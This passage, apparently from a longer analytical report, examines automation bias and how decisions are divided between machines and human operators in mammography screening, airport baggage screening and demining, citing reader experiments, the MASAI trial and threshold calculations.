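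The experiment does not show that lowering the threshold by itself reduced detection. Its first two machines had nearly the same d′ and so differed mainly in threshold, and both helped screeners with bare explosives. An organisation has to check its own operation for the reversal in the invented table. It can do so by planting targets and recording both whether the machine flagged each one and whether the operator acted. Estimating a compliance rate of about 80 per cent to within three points takes roughly 680 true alarms at each threshold. Operators also need time to get used to the new false alarm rate before the test, or the test will measure the compliance they learned under the old one.

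## Automation bias: what operators miss when the machine is wrong

Automation bias occurs when operators trust a machine too much and follow it when it is wrong. Airport screeners who wave through a true alarm make the opposite error of trusting it too little. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it in medicine.

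Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the machine misses a danger and the operator, relying on it, misses it too. For example, a radiologist might notice a faint shadow but send the woman home because the software marked nothing. In an error of commission, the machine raises a false alarm and the operator acts on it against better evidence, for instance by recalling a healthy woman whose mammogram would have looked normal without the software's mark. Where a miss is lethal, omission is usually the worse error, because the operator is there partly to catch what the machine misses.

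### When following a wrong machine is reasonable

Even an operator who reasons perfectly will sometimes make an error because she relied on a machine that is usually correct. Suppose a radiologist has 1,000 mammograms, each with a finding that she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of being cancer. She recalls women at a probability of 2 per cent or more, so without help she recalls all 1,000 and finds all 50 cancers. She then starts using software that finds 90 per cent of cancers, flags 10 per cent of healthy women and makes errors unrelated to her own. It flags 45 of the cancers and 95 of the healthy women. The other 860 mammograms include five cancers, or about 0.6 per cent, which is below her threshold, so she should recall none of them. She now misses five cancers and avoids 855 needless recalls, or 171 for each miss. Her 2 per cent threshold implies that one miss is as bad as 49 needless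 recalls, so by her own standard the avoided recalls outweigh the missed cancers.

If a researcher tested her only on those five cancers, her detection rate would fall from 100 per cent to zero. The fall would show only that she gives the software some weight, as she should, but the researcher might mistake it for severe automation bias.

If she instead thought a miss was as bad as 1,000 needless recalls, she should recall all 860 women despite the software. So whether an operator relies too much on the absence of an alarm depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, as well as on the machine's accuracy.

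*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines over-reliance by comparing how often a person goes with the AI with how often a perfectly rational person would do so in the same position. It separates this from the loss that occurs when people follow the AI the right number of times but on the wrong occasions. They may accept its advice when their own judgement is better and reject it when theirs is worse. Telling them to trust the machine less would not help with this second problem.

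Some professionals rely on AI too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, a mistake called automation neglect. They also overlooked that the AI's evidence overlapped with their own. A tumour hidden in dense tissue, for instance, is hard for both the radiologist and the software to see. In such cases, the absence of a mark is weaker evidence against a tumour than the example above suggests, because that example assumed their errors were unrelated.

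Bad advice can also mislead people who don't think it comes from a machine. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by people, some of it labelled as coming from an AI. According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong advice made the clinicians significantly less accurate whichever label it had. Some of the automation bias reported in experiments may therefore be deference to advice in general.

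### Planted errors in mammography

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, where 1 means no visible abnormality and 5 means probable cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

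The table gives the share of mammograms each group rated correctly. The experience levels come from *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023). The last column is a calculated average of the two rates, weighted for 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| Experience with mammograms | Readers | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong | All 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
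| 0 to 2 months | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| About 13 months | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| About 11 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the system's suggestion was wrong. They had little reason to expect so many errors. After ten correct suggestions in a row, someone with no earlier opinion of the system would reasonably put the chance that the next one was correct at 11 in 12, but the true chance was 7 in 10.

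A reader who copied every suggestion would have scored 70 per cent, better than both of the less experienced groups. Readers in those groups were poor at telling good advice from bad. They rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions and still misread most of the mammograms that came with incorrect ones. They might have done even better by ignoring the suggestions than by copying them, but the experiment did not test unaided reading.

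Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found much the same with 92 radiologists, who rated each breast separately on 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong by one or two categories. The radiologists were right 78 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28 per cent when it was wrong. Overall they were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the suggestions, and when they disagreed with a suggestion they were wrong 70 per cent of the time. They had to press a button to see each suggestion, and were right 65 per cent of the time when they looked and 61 per cent when they didn't, though they may have chosen not to look mainly on cases that seemed obvious. On these numbers, the average radiologist would have been more accurate if they had trusted the suggestions more.

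That comparison counts every error equally, but a rating that is too low can delay cancer treatment. In 54 per cent of the cases where Rezazade Mehrizi's radiologists rated a breast too low, they had looked at a suggestion that was also too low. Ratings may also miss part of the effect. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose both a category and how to manage the patient. In 19.4 per cent of the cases where they chose the right category despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the estimate.

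Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan measured more directly how often wrong advice changes a reader's mind. Their paper, *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, appeared in *European Radiology* in 2026, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes it in detail. Six radiologists read 200 examinations, half of them with cancer, in three rounds at least a month apart. They worked unaided in the first round, with an AI's recommendations in the second, and with both recommendations and heatmaps in the third. The heatmaps coloured the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The researchers shifted 30 per cent of the AI's recommendations by one BI-RADS category without telling the radiologists.

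When the radiologists saw an altered recommendation before deciding, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases, or 36 per cent. When they saw it only after an initial reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 cases, or 34 per cent. The changed answers are better evidence of influence, because some readers who saw the recommendation first might have chosen a neighbouring category anyway. The rates are so similar that withholding the output until the reader has decided may achieve little if the reader can then revise the decision.

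A changed answer doesn't show why the reader changed it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainees for their reasons. When they changed a category, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted it more than their own first judgement, or that their reason was something else or unclear. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. That trust can be sensible, but agreement is good evidence only if the AI and the reader make different mistakes.

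In all three mammography experiments with planted errors, 27 to 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong. The Milan researchers say their experiment shows that wrong advice sways readers, but does not estimate how often this happens in a clinic. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports a lower figure from pathology, where 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI. Incorrect advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7 per cent, although the AI improved performance overall. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

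### Cancers that the software missed

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) included the unaided comparison that Dratsch's experiment lacked, and reported results separately for cancers the software missed and for its false alarms. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with Lunit's software, which marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. Cameras tracked their eyes both times. The software's results were real, but the researchers had selected many of the cases because the software got them wrong.

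| | Software positive | Software negative |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 |
| No cancer | 14 | 6 |

Readers working unaided detected a median of 71 per cent (ten) of the 14 cancers that the software missed, but with AI they detected 39 per cent (five or six). Their median specificity on the software's 14 false alarms rose from 21 to 39 per cent with AI, so they correctly cleared five or six of these women instead of three.

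In this selection of cases, the software was positive for 65 per cent of the women with cancer and 70 per cent of those without, so a woman with a negative result was slightly more likely to have cancer than one with a positive result. A perfectly rational reader who knew this would have ignored the software, but one who expected it to work as well as in ordinary screening would have given it some weight and missed some of the 14 cancers. The fall of 32 points therefore shows how strongly the readers responded to the software, but perhaps only part of it was bias.

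Eye tracking gives some evidence that the readers also searched less. In cases where the software missed the cancer, they fixated 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the researchers interpret this as reduced search effort. It is sensible for a reader to weigh the software's result against her own evidence, but she has less to weigh if she stops collecting it. However, a 6 per cent drop in the fixation rate seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections, unless the missing fixations were mostly on tumours. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and discounted it because the software had not marked it.

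The rise in specificity is harder to explain, because readers who ignored the false marks would have done only as well as before. Low scores may have reassured them that the marked regions were probably harmless. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious region when reading unaided. The software gave it three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and only two readers then marked anything.

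Alternatively, the readers may have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. They recalled fewer of the women whose cancers the software had missed (39 instead of 71 per cent) and fewer of the healthy women it had flagged (61 instead of 79 per cent). These drops are about 0.8 and 0.5 standard deviations on the scale used for d′. The 26 cancers that the software marked correctly would be a good test of this explanation, because a general reluctance to recall should have reduced detection of those cancers too.

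### How marks redirect attention

When the software is accurate, looking less at the parts of the image it hasn't marked can help. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI marks. With the marks, the radiologists fixated on 9.5 per cent of the breast area instead of 11.1 per cent, and looked at the region containing the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. The area under their ROC curve rose from 0.93 to 0.97, and reading time hardly changed. They found 87.2 per cent of the cancers instead of 81.7 per cent, although chance could explain that difference.

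In this study, the software alone did better than the radiologists did with its help. Jeremy Wolfe, whose experiments on rare targets appear above, wrote in an editorial that the readers "could have had more faith" in the AI, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. Gommers said that low scores probably reassured the radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025). This saves effort when the low score is right, but it could also lead radiologists to overlook a cancer that the software has missed.

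A mark in the wrong place can also draw attention away from a danger elsewhere in the image. Huegli and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment with airport screeners (the previous section covers its results on bombs). The simulated machine marked only possible explosives, but the screeners also had to find 32 guns and 32 knives. Each screener saw 32 false alarms. For one group, all were on harmless bags. For another, all were on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image. A third group had 16 of each.

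Screeners found about 8 percentage points fewer knives when false alarms occurred on bags with weapons. This average understates the effect on bags that had both a knife and a false alarm, because they held only half of the knives in the group whose false alarms were all on bags with weapons, and only a quarter in the mixed group, which also had false alarms on bags without weapons. If detection fell only for those bags, and the overall drop was about 8 points in both groups, then detection on those bags fell by roughly 16 points in the first group and 32 in the mixed group. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners whose false alarms always accompanied a weapon learned to look for one, while those in the mixed group could not rely on this. Detection fell less for guns, which are easier to recognise.

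A screener can judge correctly that the marked object is not a bomb, clear the bag and miss the knife beside it. Automation bias in the usual sense does not fully describe this error. Huegli and colleagues think that dealing with the mark may lead screeners to stop searching. In an earlier experiment with black-and-white images, students missed most of the targets when the alarm marked the wrong place. Detection fell less among professionals, but 24 per cent of the images they saw contained threats. The researchers expect misplaced alarms to do more harm at real checkpoints, where threats are much rarer. Searching every flagged bag, the remedy described earlier for ignored alarms, would also give staff a chance to find the knife.

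### Should the threshold favour fewer machine misses?

Taib and colleagues concluded that software makers should choose algorithms and thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because "human readers may dismiss false-positive suggestions". If readers can correct the machine's false alarms but not its misses, it should be set to produce fewer misses, even if that means more false alarms.

Automation bias makes it more valuable to prevent a miss by the software, because readers find fewer of the cancers it misses. The formula for system detection in the previous section, h·c + (1 − h)·u, helps to show the size of this effect. Suppose a lower threshold raises the software's detection rate, h, from 90 to 95 per cent, and readers act on 90 per cent of its true marks. If readers still found 71 per cent of the cancers that the software missed, the change would add nearly 10 detections per 1,000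 cancers. If they found only 39 per cent, as in the Nottingham experiment, it would add about 25.

The calculation assumes that the extra marks don't change how readers respond to true ones. If the share of true marks that readers act on fell from 90 to 87 per cent, the gain would disappear. The airport screeners in the 2020 experiment dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives when only 30 per cent of alarms were true. In Taib's test, 65 per cent of the software's positive results were true, but in ordinary screening the share is far lower, about 1 in 30 for the UCLA system even at its higher threshold. A reader who has dismissed hundreds of false marks may treat the next true one differently from a reader who has seen 60 selected cases.

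Even in the experiment, readers using AI failed to dismiss many of its false alarms. The median reader recalled about 61 per cent of the healthy women whom the software had wrongly flagged. That is fewer than without AI, but no screening programme could recall healthy women at that rate.

Extra marks may also slow readers down. Median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Images with many marks may be harder to read anyway, so the marks may not have caused the whole difference. If they did, and a lower threshold moved 300 of every 1,000 cases from no marks to at least four, it would add 45 minutes to the roughly seven hours needed to read the 1,000. Taib and colleagues therefore add that changes should not increase the number of marks. Lowering a given system's threshold does increase it, so their two recommendations are compatible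 only if the algorithm improves. Their results therefore support buying better software more than lowering the threshold of existing software. The software they studied already marked regions scoring as low as 10 out of 100.

The experiment is also small. It measured omission on 14 cancers, and using ten readers does not make those cancers more representative of the ones software misses in practice. Two-thirds of the women had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred in ordinary screening. Hall also notes that the readers had little experience of using AI. Over time, they might learn its weaknesses, or they might trust it more after months without a visible error. Reader experiments cannot settle whether AI helps readers find more cancers than it causes them to miss in practice. That requires studies of ordinary screening such as Sweden's MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to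 have their mammograms read with or without AI.

### What experience and training did not fix

Experienced readers usually do better against wrong advice, but experience seems to protect them more against errors of commission than errors of omission. Dratsch and colleagues found that beginners were significantly more likely than experienced readers to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers with false AI marks on brain artery scans. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Taib's readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, also coped with false marks but missed many more of the cancers that the software had missed.

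A plausible reason is that an expert can examine a falsely marked region and recognise a harmless cyst. When the machine misses an abnormality, she has no marked region to check, so her knowledge helps only if she searches the whole image as carefully as she would without the machine.

There is little evidence on whether experience reduces automation bias. In the Milan study, the least experienced radiologists followed altered recommendations in 41.7 per cent of the cases where they saw the AI first, against 30.0 per cent for the most experienced, but each group had only two radiologists. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference by experience among their 92 radiologists, more than half of whom read fewer than ten mammograms a week.

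The researchers also tested whether a warning helps. Some radiologists first watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, while others watched one about its strengths, one that covered both, or no video. Error rates did not differ significantly between these groups. Nor did they differ between radiologists who saw only the AI's suggestion, those who also saw a heatmap, and those who saw a heatmap and a chart of the features behind the suggestion. With 92 people in seven groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but it would probably have shown an effect if a video had made people resist most wrong suggestions.

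Heatmaps produced better results in the Milan study, where the rate at which radiologists followed altered recommendations fell from 36 to 18 per cent when the AI came first. But the heatmap round came last, after the radiologists had already read the same images twice, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. The studies may also disagree because the heatmaps in the larger experiment were drawn by a senior radiologist rather than generated by an algorithm. Pesapane, who led the Milan study, warns that a heatmap shows where the software found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

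Huegli's airport screeners still missed more knives when alarms were misplaced, despite practice with feedback. Before the test, they learned that an alarm could be false while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag, and they completed 66 practice images with the answer shown after each. Dratsch's practice images may have increased automation bias, since the suggestions on all ten were correct.

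Other proposals have less evidence behind them. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), Dratsch suggests holding readers accountable for their own decisions and teaching them how the system reasons. Pesapane wants radiologists to write a line each time they overrule the software or it overrules them, so that after a year they know where the tool fails on the department's patients. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, recommends that each hospital regularly test its software on a separate set of local cases, noting that an update can change the performance readers have learned to expect.

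Such tests and records matter because ordinary work gives a reader few chances to learn about the machine's misses. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year at the English rate of 9 cancers per 1,000 women sees about 45 cancers. If the software misses a tenth of them, she has four or five chances a year to find one without its help. If she misses one too, she may not find out until the woman develops symptoms, if she finds out at all. With a training set, she could review 20 such cancers in a morning and learn after each one what she had overlooked. None of these experiments tested training of that kind.

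## Who may declare an item safe: the machine, the operator or both

Operators sometimes ignore a true alarm or trust a machine that has missed a dangerous item. How often either mistake lets the item through depends on which decisions the organisation leaves to the machine.

Four arrangements are common. A machine can advise, as when mammography software marks suspicious spots and a radiologist decides about every woman. It can sort items into lighter and heavier checks, for instance by sending some mammograms to one reader and others to two. It can decide alone whether to clear an item or send it to a search. Or it can decide the easy cases and abstain on the rest, which go to a person.

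If the machine only advises or sorts, a person looks at every item, and a dangerous one gets through only if that person fails to act. If the machine clears items by itself, any dangerous item it misses gets through.

### Abstention as two thresholds

Singh and colleagues trace abstention to a rule devised by C. K. Chow, which treats human review as a third choice with its own price. Measure all costs in false alarms, so that a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs r and a review costs c. Suppose at first that the reviewer is always right. For an item with probability p of being dangerous, the average costs are

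clearing it: r × p

raising an alarm: 1 − p

asking for a review: c

An alarm here means an immediate search, biopsy or excavation, which the rule assumes will find any danger. A review is a less demanding check, such as a second look at the image. The choice with the lowest expected loss is to clear the item when p is below c/r, raise an alarm when p is above 1 − c, and review the item in between.

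Suppose that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms and a review is a tenth as bad as one false alarm. Without a reviewer, the classifier should raise an alarm when the probability that an item is dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,001. With a reviewer, it should clear items below 1 in 10,000, raise an alarm above 90 per cent and refer everything else. An item at 1 in 2,000 would pass under the single threshold but now goes to the reviewer, because clearing it has an expected loss of 0.5 false alarms, compared with 0.1 for a review.

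Real reviewers make mistakes. If the reviewer misses a share m of the dangerous items and flags a share f of the harmless ones, a review costs c + p·m·r + (1 − p)·f on average. The classifier should then

clear the item if p < (c + f) / (r(1 − m) + f)

raise an alarm if p > (1 − f − c) / (1 − f + m·r)

| | Clear below | Raise an alarm above |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,001 |
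| Perfect reviewer | 1 in 10,000 | 90% |
| Reviewer who misses 20% and wrongly flags 5% | 1 in 5,300 | 0.42% |

The reviewer's errors nearly double the lower threshold and cut the upper one by a factor of more than 200. For example, if this reviewer judges an item with a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, the resulting 0.2 per cent chance of a miss carries as much expected harm as two false alarms, while searching the item at once carries less than one. Where a miss is lethal, even a fairly good reviewer should not be able to dismiss a strong alarm.

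Abstention is worthwhile only if the reviews it requires cause less loss than the errors it prevents. Singh and colleagues calculate the break-even loss per review by dividing the loss from errors that abstention prevents by the number of items it refers. If referring 38 items in 100 prevents errors equivalent to ten false alarms, each review must cause less loss than about a quarter of a false alarm.

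The mammography software developer Vara (2026) describes such an arrangement, called decision referral. The software decides the cases in which its confidence is very high and refers the harder ones to a radiologist. One part of the software identifies normal examinations, and another, the "safety net", identifies those that look like cancer.

### Evidence for raising alarms and for dismissing them

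The two thresholds need different evidence, because a needless alarm is soon discovered, while a wrong dismissal may not be. For the fallible reviewer in the table, an organisation can check whether items above the upper threshold deserve an immediate search by searching 1,000 of them. If ten are dangerous, the true share is very probably above 0.42 per cent. The data come from searches that the alarms trigger anyway.

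Checking the lower threshold is much harder. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 5,300 cleared items are dangerous, a tester needs about 16,000 cleared items, all verified as harmless independently of the machine. In breast screening, this verification means following women for years. At an airport, so few bags contain bombs that 16,000 harmless cleared bags would be almost no evidence that the machine can detect them, so the tester has to plant targets instead.

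A poor detector can also be fit for flagging mines but unfit for declaring ground safe. Suppose a machine finds only half of all mines but almost never raises a false alarm. Its alarms would help deminers, but they would still have to search everywhere else as before, because the machine would have missed the other half of the mines.

Letting the machine raise alarms can still cause harm, because extra false alarms can make operators sceptical or draw their eyes away from another threat, as the experiments with screeners showed. But an organisation can observe these effects, whereas it may never learn of an item that the machine wrongly cleared.

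### MASAI: sorting mammograms in Sweden

The best evidence on sorting comes from the MASAI trial, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The trial ran at four Swedish screening sites. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. In the other group, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total. A radiologist therefore looked at every mammogram, so the software never cleared a woman by itself.

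The software did more than sort examinations. The radiologists saw the score of every examination. For scores of 8 to 10, they first looked at the images unmarked, then saw marks on suspicious areas. They were told to recall the women in the top 1 per cent unless the finding was an obvious false positive, so the software could almost raise alarms on its own. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read.

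*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reported the final results of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women. Of these, 19 dropped out of the analysis. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, including those found within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

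| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers of stage T2 or above | 38 | 48 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12 per cent fewer interval cancers than the control group (ratio 0.88, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to call the new procedure non-inferior if it resulted in at most 20 per cent more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18 per cent more, was just within that margin. The trial did not establish a reduction, although a breast radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) called the 12 per cent fall a clinically relevant improvement.

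The margin is a value judgement, like any cost ratio. Lång and colleagues say they considered both the readers' workload and the number of interval cancers when they chose it. A 20 per cent increase would have meant one more interval cancer for about every 2,800 women. In the first 80,000 women, the AI group needed 44.3 per cent fewer readings, or about 2,600 fewer per 2,800 women. The margin therefore accepts up to one additional interval cancer for about every 2,600 readings saved.

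The higher detection rate was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer appearing afterwards. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, gives the rates at screening as 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without. On these figures, radiologists with AI found about 75 more cancers than the control group, while only about 11 fewer appeared later. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some may have become dangerous after that, so finding them early could save lives, but others may never have done any harm. Among the first 80,000 women, 22 of the 41 additional cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

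The results apply to one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. They also cannot show which part of the procedure helped, because the AI group got the sorting, the scores, the marks and the recall instruction together.

Earlier mammography software only gave advice, marking suspicious spots for a radiologist who had already read the image. American clinics adopted this computer-aided detection widely after regulators approved it in 1998. Large comparisons by Joshua Fenton and colleagues in 2007 and Constance Lehman and colleagues in 2015 found no significant gain in detection, and Fenton's group found more needless recalls. MASAI's designers limited the marks to about 30 per cent of examinations, partly to avoid disturbing the radiologists.

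The improvement may not depend on sorting. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Detection was 13.8 per cent higher with AI support, and recalls did not change significantly. The older systems may have failed because their marks were poor, not because software should not be used to advise radiologists.

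### How MASAI fits with automation bias

The trial seems to contradict the experiment by Taib and colleagues, whose readers found 32 percentage points fewer of the cancers that the software had missed. Both results can be right, because the experiment deliberately used many such cancers and the trial took them as they came. If the software misses a share m of all cancers, the overall change in the readers' detection rate is

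(1 − m) × gain on the cancers it flags − m × loss on the cancers it misses

Suppose the software misses 10 per cent of cancers and readers' detection rate for those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. This lowers the overall detection rate by 3.2 points. A gain of about 3.6 points (3.2/0.9) on the other 90 per cent would offset this loss.

The overall gain in MASAI was 6.7 points. If its readers were as susceptible as Taib's, their detection of the flagged cancers must have risen by about 11 points. The comparison is rough because MASAI's control group had two readers for every image, while Taib's readers worked alone.

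A 10 per cent miss rate is a reasonable assumption for this software. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same version in which 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers found at screening scored 10. The remaining 10 to 13 per cent are most at risk of being missed under MASAI's procedure, because their scans get one reader instead of two, and that reader sees a reassuring score.

The balance could change with different software. If readers gain 11 points on flagged cancers and lose 32 on missed ones, the benefit disappears once the software misses about 26 per cent of cancers. The UCLA system described earlier missed about a quarter of them at its higher threshold. A clinic that copies MASAI's procedure with another product, or after an update, therefore cannot assume it will get MASAI's result.

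### Mammograms that nobody reads

Some researchers have gone further and let software clear women without a reader. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging* describes an early simulation by Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues, in which a low threshold removed 17 per cent of the workload and 1 per cent of the examinations with cancer. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, readers are spared about 2,800 examinations for each cancer the software dismisses. Readers would have missed some of those cancers anyway, so the number of additional missed cancers is somewhat lower.

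Elías-Cabot and colleagues tried this on 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Transpara, in the same version used in MASAI, declared low-risk examinations normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. According to a summary on cancer.fr, the workload fell by 63.6 per cent compared with ordinary double reading, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8 per cent, so the strategy failed the non-inferiority test for recalls. With ordinary digital mammograms, it found 1.6 more cancers and recalled 13 more women per 1,000 screened, or about eight extra recalls for each extra cancer.

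By the relative weights given to errors earlier, eight recalls for a cancer is well worth accepting. The gain in detection must have come from the examinations that radiologists read with AI support, because clearing a woman cannot find a cancer. It is therefore not evidence that the software cleared the right women, and it can hide cancers missed among those it cleared. Only a count of the cancers in that group, including those that appear later, would reveal them.

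In ScreenTrustCAD, another study in the 2026 review, AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). One radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many. A screening service short of radiologists might reasonably prefer one radiologist plus AI, which halves the radiologists' reading and still leaves a person to catch what the software misses.

### Sending flagged bags straight to a search

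In on-screen alarm resolution, screeners may clear a bag the machine has flagged after studying its image. Automatic referral removes that option by sending every flagged bag to a search. In both cases, screeners can still stop a bag that the machine has passed.

Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues compared automatic referral, on-screen resolution and screening without a machine in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018), with screeners from two international airports. Automatic referral gave the best detection. It also produced slightly more false alarms, though the researchers thought a checkpoint could cope with them. Experienced screeners detected complete bombs well without help, and the machine improved only their detection of bare explosives. It improved newer screeners' detection of both.

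After a 2022 experiment with bombs inside electronic devices, Huegli and colleagues recommended automatic referral, in which every flagged bag is searched. They had tested only on-screen resolution, in which screeners decide from the image whether to dismiss an alarm. The screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms and roughly nine-tenths of the false ones. Searching every flagged bag would have found another five or six of the 12 flagged bombs, but it would also have required about 30 more needless searches, or five or six for each additional bomb found.

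Automatic referral would cost far more per additional bomb found at a real airport than in the experiment. If one bag in ten million contained a bomb and the machine and screeners performed as they did in the experiment, it would add between 2 and 2.5 million needless searches for each additional bomb found. At the $10 per false alarm assumed earlier, those searches would cost $20 million to $25 million. An airport that values an airliner and its passengers at $100 million or more should pay this, provided that the search finds nearly every bomb.

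An airport may not have enough staff to search every bag the machine flags. Huegli and colleagues report that the machines European rules require for leaving laptops in bags flag 6 to 20 per cent of harmless luggage, whereas CASRA estimated that a checkpoint can search about 5 per cent without extra staff. An airport could send bags with the strongest alarms straight to a search and let screeners judge the weaker ones. Leaving laptops in bags also saves time at the trays, and some of that time could be used for searches. Huegli and colleagues add that screeners must still inspect every image, because the machines miss certain bombs that only a person can recognise.

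### When deminers may ignore a signal

A deminer with an ordinary metal detector has to treat every signal as a possible mine, whereas the operator of a dual-sensor detector can use its radar to judge that some signals come from scrap. In *Handheld Standoff Mine Detection System (HSTAMIDS) Field Evaluation in Thailand*, Doheny, Burke and colleagues tested how many mines operators miss when they make this judgement.

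In 2004 the team, which belonged largely to the US Army programme behind the evaluation, buried 110 mines without explosive in ten lanes near the Cambodian border, with anti-personnel mines 5 centimetres deep and anti-tank mines at 10. Two local deminers used their usual metal detector. Two experienced Americans and five newly trained deminers used the dual-sensor detector, putting down a red chip for a mine and a white one for clutter. Each group covered the lanes four times, which gave about 440 encounters with a mine.

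The metal detector found 76 per cent of the mines in the test. It found only 29 per cent of the low-metal anti-tank mines, which made up almost a third of the total, but 97 per cent of all the others. The same detector would have looked excellent in a district without low-metal anti-tank mines.

| | Experienced dual-sensor operators | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| Mines that got a chip of either colour | 99.7% | 98% |
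| Mines that got a red chip | 94% | 86% |
| Mines marked as clutter | about 25 of 440 | about 53 of 440 |
| Pieces of clutter detected | 806 | 713 |
| Clutter marked as a mine | 183 | 232 |

The experienced operators failed to detect one mine out of 440 and dismissed about 25 that they had detected. Nearly all of their misses therefore happened because they were allowed to dismiss a signal as clutter. The trainees failed to detect about nine mines and dismissed 53 that they had detected.

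In return, the experienced operators avoided digging up 623 pieces of clutter, or 25 for each mine they dismissed, and the trainees avoided nine per mine. Avoiding nine holes would not justify leaving a mine in the ground, but the test lanes held far more mines than a real field. Doheny and colleagues report that in one month of 2003 the local unit removed seven anti-personnel mines and about 4,500 metal fragments from 11,872 square metres. At the trial's error rates, experienced operators would have avoided digging about 8,700 holes there for each mine they dismissed, and trainees about 3,600.

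Deminers could use the time saved to clear other land. Each signal took the Thai deminers at least 20 minutes to investigate, so the month's field would take about 1,700 hours to scan and dig with a metal detector. With the dual-sensor detector, experienced operators who ignored signals they judged to be clutter would need about 600. In the same 1,700 hours, they could clear nearly three such fields and remove about 19 mines instead of seven, but they would leave about one mine in ground they had declared safe.

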